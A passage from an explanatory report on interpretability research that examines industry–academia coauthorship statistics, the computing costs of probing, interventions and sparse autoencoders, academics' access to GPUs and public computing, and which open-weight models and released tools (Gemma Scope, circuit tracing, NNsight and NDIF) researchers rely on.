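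Software can also assign the wrong employer. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took affiliations for 106,622 conference papers from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Its table of the most-cited papers lists no institution for BERT, a language model from Google. It credits Sentence-BERT to a company called Ubiquitous Energy, although the work came from the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab at a German university. The team identified companies with 171 keywords, including "tech" and "inc", which could mislabel universities because "tech" also occurs in "Georgia Tech" and "inc" in "Princeton".

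Li and colleagues report that "industry collaboration" in machine learning fell to 11.4% of papers in 2020–2024. The label is misleading, since a paper written entirely at Google would count. The fall is also doubtful. Their measure of international collaboration in the same field dropped sharply in the same period, to 5%. They suggest that industry collaboration fell because companies turned to other topics, and that international collaboration fell because relations between the United States and China worsened. But both measures depend on affiliations, so a batch of papers with missing affiliations would lower both.

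Counts limited to conference proceedings also leave out Anthropic's Transformer Circuits articles. If most of those articles have only company authors, omitting them makes companies look more collaborative than they are.

### Company papers in NLP

The most complete count for a field close to interpretability covers NLP. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified the author affiliations on 58,687 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. They found at least one industry author on 16,226 papers (27.65%) and only industry authors on 1,574 (2.68%). About nine in ten of the papers with an industry author (14,652, or 25% of the whole set) also had an author from outside industry.

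"Outside industry" includes more than universities, because Bosten and Kleinberg group research institutes and nonprofits with them. A paper by Anthropic and EleutherAI would therefore look the same in their data as a company–university paper. Bosten and Kleinberg also excluded 3,687 papers with missing or garbled affiliations. The overall figure would fall to 26.0% if none of these papers had an industry author and rise to 31.9% if all of them did, so the exclusions create less uncertainty than the missing graduates do in the Taulbee Survey.

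The share of papers with an industry author was below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, two of the field's leading conferences, but 18% at workshops. The workshop figure is an average across all NLP subjects, so it is weak evidence about interpretability workshops such as BlackboxNLP.

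Bosten and Kleinberg say any paper with an industry author has a conflict of interest, though they stress that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it. Their worry comes from medicine, where studies paid for by drug companies more often favour those companies' products. They have not shown anything similar in NLP. They propose that ACL require authors to declare such interests when they submit a paper, as many journals already do.

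### Fewer joint papers than chance would produce

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied about 127,000 AI preprints posted between 2021 and 2025. Their conclusion seems to contradict the nine-in-ten figure, which suggests close collaboration. They asked how many joint papers there would be if authors teamed up at random. This comparison is useful because the average team grew from 4.4 to 5.5 authors over the period, and larger teams are more likely to include both sectors by chance.

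Suppose a fraction p of authors work for companies and the rest for universities. A random team of k people includes nobody from a company with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and nobody from a university with probability pᵏ. The expected share of joint papers is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − pᵏ.

Maganur and Kejriwal averaged the share of joint papers expected by chance over the team sizes in each month, then divided the observed share by that average. An index of 1 means joint papers are as common as expected by chance. If 20% of authors work in industry and every team has five members, the expected share is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.672, or about 67%. An index of 0.4 would then mean that 0.4 × 67%, or about 27%, of papers were joint.

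The real index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, with no lasting upward trend, but missing affiliations account for part of the shortfall. In 2025, the software could not classify 16,462 of the 44,832 papers. These papers stay in the monthly total, so they raise the expected number of joint papers but cannot count as observed ones. In December 2025, the index fell to 0.006 because the software had identified only 12 joint papers among more than 3,000, and the researchers excluded that month as incomplete.

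To correct for the gap, they inspected 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions. The index rose to between 0.33 and 0.47. This estimate is better, but it relies on small samples, which affect the trends most. Before the correction, company-only papers grew by 36% in 2025 and joint papers by 16%. The corrected figures are 20% for company-only papers and 48% for joint papers. This reversal is largely due to a few papers, since 15 of the 50 sampled for 2025 were joint, compared with 10 of the 50 for 2024.

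The baseline also relies on a guess, because the software labels papers and not individual authors. Maganur and Kejriwal assume that every joint paper has equal numbers of company and university authors. Under that assumption, their published paper counts and average team sizes imply that about 28% of all authors work in industry. If academics made up four-fifths of joint papers' authors, the figure would be about 18%, and the expected share of joint papers for a team of five would drop from 81% to 63%. The index would rise by a bit under a third but stay well below 1.

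### Why both findings can be true

Before the correction, the preprint data set had 24,190 joint company-university papers and 7,266 with only company authors, so 77% of company papers were joint even though the index was low.

The two figures measure different things. Suppose there are 100 papers with five authors each, of which 27 are joint, three come from companies alone and 70 come from universities alone. Of the 30 papers with a company author, 27 (90%) are joint. But if 100 of the 500 authors work for companies (about three on each joint paper), assigning authors to papers at random would produce about 67 joint papers instead of 27. Most of the shortfall comes from the 70 papers with no company author.

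Even if nine in ten papers with a company author also have a university author, that is less than chance would produce. Companies employ a minority of the people who write AI papers, so a company researcher who picked coauthors at random would nearly always end up with at least one academic. If 20% of authors work in industry and each paper has five authors, only about one company paper in 2,100 would have no university author.

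Maganur and Kejriwal think the cost of computing is a likely reason for the low index, because it may limit university researchers' role in the most expensive projects. The index can't confirm this, because people mostly write papers with colleagues and students at their own institution, and two universities in different countries would probably also score well below 1. A fairer benchmark would compare company–university pairs with pairs from two different universities. If cost were steadily reducing collaboration between the sectors, one would also expect the index to have fallen as models became far more expensive to train, but it stayed roughly level.

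### Who leads joint papers

Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted affiliations directly from papers instead of using the databases. Their set covers 20,549 papers presented between 2010 and 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences. Where three automatic methods disagreed about an institution, people looked it up, which took about 35 hours. Of these papers, 1,919, or 9%, were joint. This is well below the NLP figure, perhaps because the set covers different conferences and excludes the busy years after 2023. By their totals, only 277 papers had no academic author, so here too nearly nine in ten company papers were joint.

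For most of the period, about 80% of the joint papers had a first author from academia, which in this study includes nonprofits. In AI the first author usually does most of the writing, and Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that academia leads these collaborations. Academia does lead the writing, but the first author is often a doctoral student, and a supervisor, a company mentor or whoever pays for the computing may have chosen the problem. If the first author is an intern who lists a university affiliation, the paper would count as led by academia even if the whole project took place inside a company.

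They also tested whether joint papers differ in content by training SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers with no company author. On equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. On the original, unbalanced mix, it did no better than guessing. The two kinds of abstract evidently have a lot in common, though the 61% suggests some difference. A classifier trained only on abstracts could also easily miss differences in which models a team studied or which results it left out.

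The study may also be a weak guide to interpretability because the companies and universities that dominate these conferences are mostly not the ones that dominate interpretability. Microsoft Research Asia has 612 joint papers and Alibaba has 544, compared with Google's 57. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten most active companies, and eight of the ten most active academic institutions are Chinese.

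### Joint papers in interpretability

There appears to be no published count of joint interpretability papers. A count could start with the field's workshops. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe earlier meetings at two major machine learning conferences, ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. They report that the second meeting drew over 600 people but give no breakdown by employer. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025. One person could classify these in an afternoon, but with so few papers, reclassifying just one would change the result by almost four percentage points.

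Combining several venues would give a larger sample, but the same paper could appear in two or three lists. The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, for example, welcomes papers that ICML's main conference has already accepted or that are under review at NeurIPS, according to the organisers' notice, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*. A useful count would remove duplicates, add the work that companies publish on their own sites, and keep nonprofits separate from universities.

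Even a perfect count of joint papers wouldn't measure how much companies influence the research agenda. A joint paper is good evidence that people from both sectors worked on the same question, and often that a company's staff, models or computing were available to the academics. It doesn't show who proposed the question or what the academics would have studied otherwise. For example, a professor may have brought a long-standing idea to a company that had the right model.

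Companies can also influence people who never write a paper with them. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder results, for example, prompted a wave of follow-up work, and any follow-up paper written entirely by university researchers would count as purely academic. A more informative test, which Bosten and Kleinberg propose for NLP, is to compare the same researchers' work before and after they gain a company affiliation. In interpretability, that could at least show whether researchers began studying different questions after changing employers.

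## How much computing does interpretability need, and who has it?

Maganur and Kejriwal suspect that the cost of computing keeps university researchers out of the most expensive AI projects. Interpretability projects vary widely in how much computing they need. Running a large model to collect data for a probe can take about a minute, while one set of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

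Researchers measure computing in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most AI programs. The estimates below are for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to *It's All Training* (2026), but real programs run well below that. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% of the peak on closely related chips, so the estimates are based on 40%.

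### The cost of each kind of work

An open-weight language model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, so it needs two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The model performs roughly two operations per weight for every token (a word or word fragment) it reads. A 100-token prompt requires 2 × 70 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which take a few hundredths of a second.

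Probes add very little to this. Running the model on 10,000 sentences of 20 tokens each takes 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or just over a minute. If a layer's activations are 8,192 numbers wide, saving one activation vector per sentence takes 164 MB, and a laptop can train the probe.

Each intervention requires another run of the model, so a single test takes only as much computing as a single prompt, but the number of tests grows quickly. In a model with 80 layers, replacing the activations at each layer and each position of a 100-token prompt takes 8,000 runs, or about five minutes. Doing the same for 1,000 prompts takes about 79 hours. Switching off a million features one at a time would take ten hours for a single prompt, so it makes sense to test only the features active on that prompt.

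Sparse autoencoders need far more data than probes. For a billion tokens, the activations at one layer take up 8,192 × 2 bytes × 10⁹, or about 16 TB, and those at all 80 layers take up 1.3 petabytes. Producing them takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 98 hours on one H100. One layer near the end of the model requires the same computation as all 80, because a single run passes through every layer, but storage grows with each layer saved.

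An autoencoder with a million features has one set of weights that turns 8,192 activations into feature strengths and another that turns them back. Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

6 × (2 × 8,192 × 10⁶) × 10⁹ ≈ 10²⁰ operations,

or 69 hours on one H100. Training the autoencoder is therefore slightly cheaper than running the model to get its data. However, the usual training method keeps four numbers for each weight, which would take up about 260 GB, so the job needs at least four 80 GB GPUs. With four H100s, both steps would take just under two days.

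Researchers who want to know how a model learns may have to train one from scratch, perhaps several times with different data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a study of alignment rather than interpretability, gives typical figures for small models. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters (in practice, weights) on 100 billion tokens took 790 GPU-hours, and training one with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens took 6,300. Meta's Llama 3 8B, still small by commercial standards, took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 7,000 times as many as the autoencoder. Researchers can avoid some of this computing by studying models whose developers published snapshots from training, such as EleutherAI's Pythia family.

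### Budgets in practice

Gemma Scope is the company project whose use of computing is best documented (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). A team at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The team stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 TB) of activations and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. GPT-3's training is usually estimated at about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took more than 6 × 10²².

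| Task | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data for a probe from a 70B model | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 1 minute |
| Intervene at every layer and position of one prompt | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | about 5 minutes |
| Train a million-feature autoencoder on one layer | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 69 hours |
| Produce activations for a billion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 98 hours |
| Train all of Gemma Scope | over 6 × 10²² | about 5 years |
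| Train Llama 3 8B from scratch | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 58 years |

Much of the difference between the single autoencoder and Gemma Scope comes from the number of layers Gemma Scope covers, but the single autoencoder was also trained on less data. It used one billion tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-feature autoencoders on 16 billion. With 16 billion tokens, one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2,700 H100-hours and 262 TB of storage.

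They also had to choose between storing activations and recomputing them for each autoencoder. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. But storing them requires enough fast disk storage. Training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model without delays required reading more than a gibibyte of data per second. A university group with plenty of GPU time but little storage would have to recompute the activations, which is more expensive.

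Other recent papers report using much less computing. In *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), an autoencoder for one layer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 116 hours on A100s, and another for a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 352 hours. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and about a third as fast. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) lists about 11 A100-hours for producing images and activations from an image generator, and about 672 for training all the autoencoders it reports.

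Even these figures can leave out most of the computing a project uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used about 84 H100-hours to train 16 autoencoders on a language model, with the largest taking about 12 each. Scoring snapshots of them on six tests took another 500–650. The whole project used an estimated two to three times the listed amount, or roughly 1,200 to 2,200 H100-hours. Evaluation took an unusually large share because it was the subject of the study, but anyone who plans only for the final training run will run short of computing.

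### What academics have

The surveys of who has GPUs cover NLP or AI in general, and none reports on interpretability researchers separately. An ACL working group ran the first large one, which received 312 responses from the NLP community over 17 days in July 2021. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto et al., 2023) reports that 62% of those who gave a number had fewer than eight GPUs. In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects because they lacked computing power.

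Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry had significantly more computing than academia, apart from a few extreme cases. Respondents at large companies reported the most GPUs, and an overall test detected a difference among the five job groups, but no two groups differed significantly once the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Fifteen people, some with as many as 3,000 GPUs, held 85.6% of the total. When answers are this uneven, comparing averages will detect only very large gaps, so the finding is weak evidence that industry and academia have equal computing.

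Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academics how many GPUs they could use for one project, of what type and for how long. They circulated the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and received answers from 50 researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

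The sample is small, and people short of GPUs may have been more eager to answer. Even so, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited the survey's figures in November 2026. The survey also comes closer than the others to asking about interpretability, since 57% of respondents used GPUs for "model analysis", which would include it. Only 17% trained language or other models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

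Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long such training would take on academic hardware. By choosing the most efficient settings, they cut the estimated time to train the billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s from 41 days to 18. The paper's title refers to the choice between a machine with four H100s, which costs about $130,000 and would finish in eight days, and one with two consumer GPUs, which costs about $4,000 and would take 108 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia would take 170 days on four A100s, longer than most respondents could keep them.

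By these figures, a typical academic with four 80 GB A100s could produce a billion tokens' worth of activations from the 70-billion-parameter model and train the autoencoder in five or six days. Producing Gemma Scope on the same GPUs would take four years. The smaller job could also be run on rented GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the smaller job would cost about $1,000, a twelfth of the $12,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing, though short-term rental costs more.

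Newer studies count the GPUs that published papers report. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that gave a number, the median was four GPUs. In 2025, only 11.7% used nine or more. Because GPUs got much faster, the median paper's peak speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the equivalent of four A100s.

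In that study, papers with an industry author reported 84.8% more computing capacity than other papers, after controlling for year, conference and topic. But only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the measure doesn't include how long the GPUs ran. Four GPUs running for an afternoon count the same as four running for six months, so the difference in computing used could be much larger or smaller.

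Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers for *Resource Democratization* and found more concern about talent and data than about computing. In a fuller report, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where they worked, says that most academics did not consider computing a major reason to leave for industry. This differs from the reasons Anca Dragan and Joey Gonzalez gave for their own choices, but does not contradict them. CSET also found that heavy users of computing worried most about access, and people who want to study frontier models are likely to be among them.

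### The long shift towards companies

Access to computing differs much less between typical researchers than between the largest projects. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models from across AI. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic labs produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers produced about 81%.

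An analysis of the hardware listed in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 found that groups with industry authors reported hardware that was, on average, five times as powerful as other groups'. The surveys that found little difference between the sectors may be just as accurate, because a few very large projects can raise an average without changing what most people have.

Companies' lead has continued to grow. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6%, and academia produced one. Five came from collaborations between the two sectors and two from other organisations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, selects the models and favours those that set records or attract many citations. The counts show who makes the models that people want to explain, but they don't measure who has the computing to explain them.

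### Public computing

Besiroglu and colleagues proposed that governments provide computing for research that companies are likely to neglect, and listed improving the interpretability of large models first. Companies have since invested heavily in interpretability, so the case for public computing is stronger for particular kinds of interpretability research, such as independent checks of a company's results, than for the field as a whole.

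The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. At the $30,000 per H100 that Khandelwal and colleagues quoted in 2024, $35 million would buy fewer than 1,200 GPUs and leave nothing to house or run them.

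An older NSF programme, ACCESS, gives researchers in any branch of science time on shared supercomputers. It approves small allocations quickly and large ones after competitive review, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current award ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer don't break down either programme's users by research topic, so their figures don't show how much public computing has gone to interpretability.

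Use of national computing resources in the United States is concentrated at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category. From 2014 to 2023, their researchers made up about 71% of users and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Researchers elsewhere may not know how to apply, or may lack staff to help them. Ordinary grants, which could pay for GPUs instead, have also become harder to win. NSF funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26% the year before.

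Some smaller countries may have more computing power per researcher. In Khandelwal and colleagues' study, a respondent in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s, while one at an American liberal arts college had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer.

### Is interpretability one of the cheaper fields?

Interpretability research certainly needs much less computing than building frontier models, but so does nearly all academic research, so it is more informative to compare it with other academic work on the same kinds of models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making that comparison. It draws on 6,517 papers from 2022–2024 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama, and a survey of 229 first authors. The accepted papers used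 a median of four GPUs. Only research on the initial training of models used significantly more than other kinds, and explainable AI, one of the fields compared, did not differ significantly from the rest.

On this evidence, interpretability uses about as much compute as neighbouring fields. But the comparison probably includes very few interpretability papers. Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to a single field, and 92% went under NLP or computer vision, so a study of circuits in a language model could easily have counted as NLP. That leaves roughly 500 papers for explainable AI, security, data mining and everything else. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, which would leave fewer than 100 of those 500. In the survey, 46% of the authors whose papers gave a number said they had used more than they reported.

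By this arithmetic, probing and small-scale intervention take little compute even on a 70-billion-parameter model, and a typical academic has enough to train one autoencoder on one layer. Training a set of autoencoders that covers a whole model takes a lot of compute. Lieberum and colleagues also note that autoencoders, unlike probes, can take a great deal of compute to train, and that this had limited research outside industry.

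Google released Gemma Scope, its set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, for free. *HalluSAE* (2026) used them to detect false statements by the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on a machine with eight RTX 4090s, GPUs sold mainly for gaming. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). EleutherAI, a nonprofit, has also released a set of autoencoders for Llama.

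Researchers who use a released set of sparse autoencoders save money but have to accept its makers' decisions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several released sets, including Qwen Scope, which covers some of Alibaba's Qwen models. The makers of Qwen Scope had filtered out unusually large activations without specifying the exact cut-off, so the paper had to test three. Outsiders who could afford to train their own set would know what it left out and could choose a different model.

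### What outsiders can't afford and what they may not do

Cost is the clearest obstacle to studying the largest open-weight models. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters would fill 2,000 GB and need at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each just to load, before any activations were saved. Few academics have that many. Storing each weight in four bits would reduce the number to seven, but it would also alter the activations researchers want to study. Shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) run large open-weight models for outside researchers, who can then work without their own GPUs.

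Extra GPUs don't give researchers access to a closed model's internals. The Sacramento experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku needs only a few runs of a small model once someone has built the tools, but researchers need Anthropic's permission to do it, whatever their budget. According to Stanford HAI, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through a programming interface, the most common form of release. Such an interface normally gives only black-box access.

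Chen and colleagues note that papers which rely on these interfaces may report no GPUs, although the company uses a great deal of computing to answer each request. A study of a closed model's outputs can therefore seem to need the least computing of any research in the field, even though its scope depends entirely on what the company allows. A university could in principle train a comparable model, but that would cost far more than any budget described here, and explaining that model would not explain the company's. Besiroglu and colleagues proposed public computing for researchers who lack hardware, and structured access or outside audits for those who lack permission.

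## Which models get studied, and who decides?

Limited access and hardware restrict most interpretability researchers outside the frontier companies to the smaller open-weight models. Which of these they choose is hard to tell because surveys of the field rarely record it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), for example, has a long table of mechanistic papers with columns for method, venue and year but none for the model. Existing counts of model use cover a single topic, stop in 2024, or include far more than interpretability.

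### From BERT to Qwen

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies, up to July 2025, of what language models know about syntax. Of these, 140 looked at internal mechanisms rather than only outputs. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the roughly 3,000 results. BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT together accounted for 62%. All four models came from companies (Google, OpenAI and Facebook), so researchers were already relying on company models before ChatGPT.

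Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 papers from an earlier survey of interpretability. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models came out during that period, so a shortage of good models only partly explains the use of weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and hardware explain much of the rest.

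More recent papers use newer models, but still small ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, uses Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, the largest takes up 18 GB. A 27-billion-parameter model would need 54 GB and wouldn't fit. In *BERTology in the Modern World*, Li and Subramani compare BERT and GPT-2 with five newer families: Pythia, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They do so because knowledge of how models encode linguistic information is still based on the early models.

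The fullest recent count of the models researchers use covers NLP in general. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the names of all the models used in 74,029 papers. Of the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight large language model, 66% used one from Meta, 38% used one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 19% used one from Google. Many used several models. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the mentions with a known size. Interpretability papers probably use small models even more often, because saving activations takes memory on top of what running the model needs.

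### How releases narrow the choice

Interpretability researchers have long studied GPT-2 because of what OpenAI chose to release. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 but withheld those of GPT-3 and its successors, and released no other open-weight language model until GPT-OSS in August 2025. For nearly six years, outsiders who wanted to look inside one of OpenAI's language models had to use GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues (2025) still include the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods. They note that researchers have studied it extensively, but that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

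Developers also decide what to publish along with the weights. Google, Alibaba and Meta release many models in two versions, from before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and the letter-counting study used both. Fewer developers publish their training data, so researchers who want to trace a behaviour back to the text that caused it tend to use Pythia or OLMo, whose nonprofit developers did.

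Software narrows the choice further. The letter-counting study used TransformerLens, a popular library for reading and altering activations, which works only with the model designs its maintainers have added. Once a model has library support, ready-made autoencoders and many earlier papers about it, it becomes the easy choice for the next project, even if a better model has come out since.

### What Google gave away

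When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, most work with sparse autoencoders on modern language models covered a single layer. Some of the best-known autoencoders were for closed models, which made it hard for anyone else to build on them. The team trained autoencoders at three points in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models: the output of the attention heads, the output of the block of neurons, and the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to and passes on. The main release has more than 30 million learned features, and its licence lets anyone reuse them.

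Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a larger set for the Gemma 3 models. The new set includes more transcoders, the kind of network that imitated Claude's neurons in the Dallas study. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to several later layers.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion |
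| Layers with autoencoders | All in the two smaller models, three in the largest | All in every model |
| Assistant versions | Three layers of the 9-billion model | All five sizes |
| Single-layer transcoders | 2-billion model only | All layers of every model |
| Cross-layer transcoders | None | 270-million and 1-billion models only |

A university group that downloads these tools skips the most expensive step of its project, training them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, for instance, starts from Gemma Scope 2. But repeating the full Dallas method on a larger Gemma model requires training a cross-layer transcoder, which Barez and colleagues note can take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

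Google DeepMind's team has lowered the priority of its basic research on sparse autoencoders but hopes others will find the tools useful. Outsiders may therefore keep using the method for years after its main supplier has moved to other work, because the trained autoencoders are free.

### What Anthropic gave away

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library that implements the method behind the Dallas study. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by two of the company's researchers. Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can trace prompts. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma examples relied on transcoders from Gemma Scope, so Anthropic's tools depended partly on a competitor's release.

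The library analyses one prompt at a time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which uses it to study how AI agents handle memory, describes the steps. The library first replaces each block of neurons with a transcoder and adds a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on that prompt. It then freezes the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, and the factors that rescale the activations. After that, every remaining connection is linear, and the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is

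A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the strength of feature s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the paths from s to t. The resulting graph is far too big to read, so researchers prune it. In the agent-memory study, they kept the 4,096 most influential features and then the smallest part of the graph that preserved 80% of the influence of its nodes and 95% of the influence of its edges.

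Tracing takes little compute once someone has trained the transcoders. Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, one of his mentors at Anthropic, report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that it takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

Other groups soon extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a Gemma 3 model that handles both images and text, which required training new transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in the graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically, which reduces the time people spend labelling them.

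The range of models has also grown. In August 2025, Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, announced support for Qwen3 4B and a joint review of circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research (Lin, 2025). According to a later issue, the library now also works with transcoders that researchers at Meta trained. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, and the German government and several philanthropic funders supported the work. The software could eventually fill the gap that Google left for larger models.

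Outsiders still cannot repeat the original experiments on Claude, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights or the transcoder it trained. Anyone can run the Dallas prompt through Gemma 2 2B and trace the result, but whether or not Gemma reaches Austin by the same route, the result would neither confirm nor count against the finding about Claude.

### Running an experiment on someone else's GPUs

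Universities and nonprofits have built much of the field's shared tools. NNsight, a free library from a team led by researchers at Northeastern University, lets people read and change the activations of almost any model written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. Its companion, NDIF, runs those experiments on models it keeps loaded. The US National Science Foundation supports both.

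Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the experiment sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value, which makes the model reverse its meaning and produce a word like "lie" instead of "truth". Run remotely, the experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that name the model, the prompt, the three neurons, their new value and the output she wants back. Her computer has an outline of the model's structure but not its weights.
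2. NNsight does not run these lines straight away. It records them as a graph of operations, converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that already hold the model. If the model is too big for one machine, every machine gets the whole graph but handles only its own slice of the weights.
4. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the server overwrites the three neurons and lets the computation continue.
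5. NDIF stores the results, and her computer downloads only the values she asked to save.

Formally, the model is a graph with values V and operations A, and an experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. The connections G ⊆ V × A′ carry activations from the model into the experiment, and the connections S ⊆ V′ × A carry altered activations back. The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a late activation to change an earlier step of the same run.

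Each experiment is a separate graph, so many people can share one loaded copy of a model without disturbing each other's work. Garçon, an internal Anthropic system with a similar purpose, needs a separate copy for each user. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, sending a job to NDIF was faster than running it on a supercomputer for models with 3 billion parameters or more, mainly because the weights were already loaded. They also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, which would take up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight.

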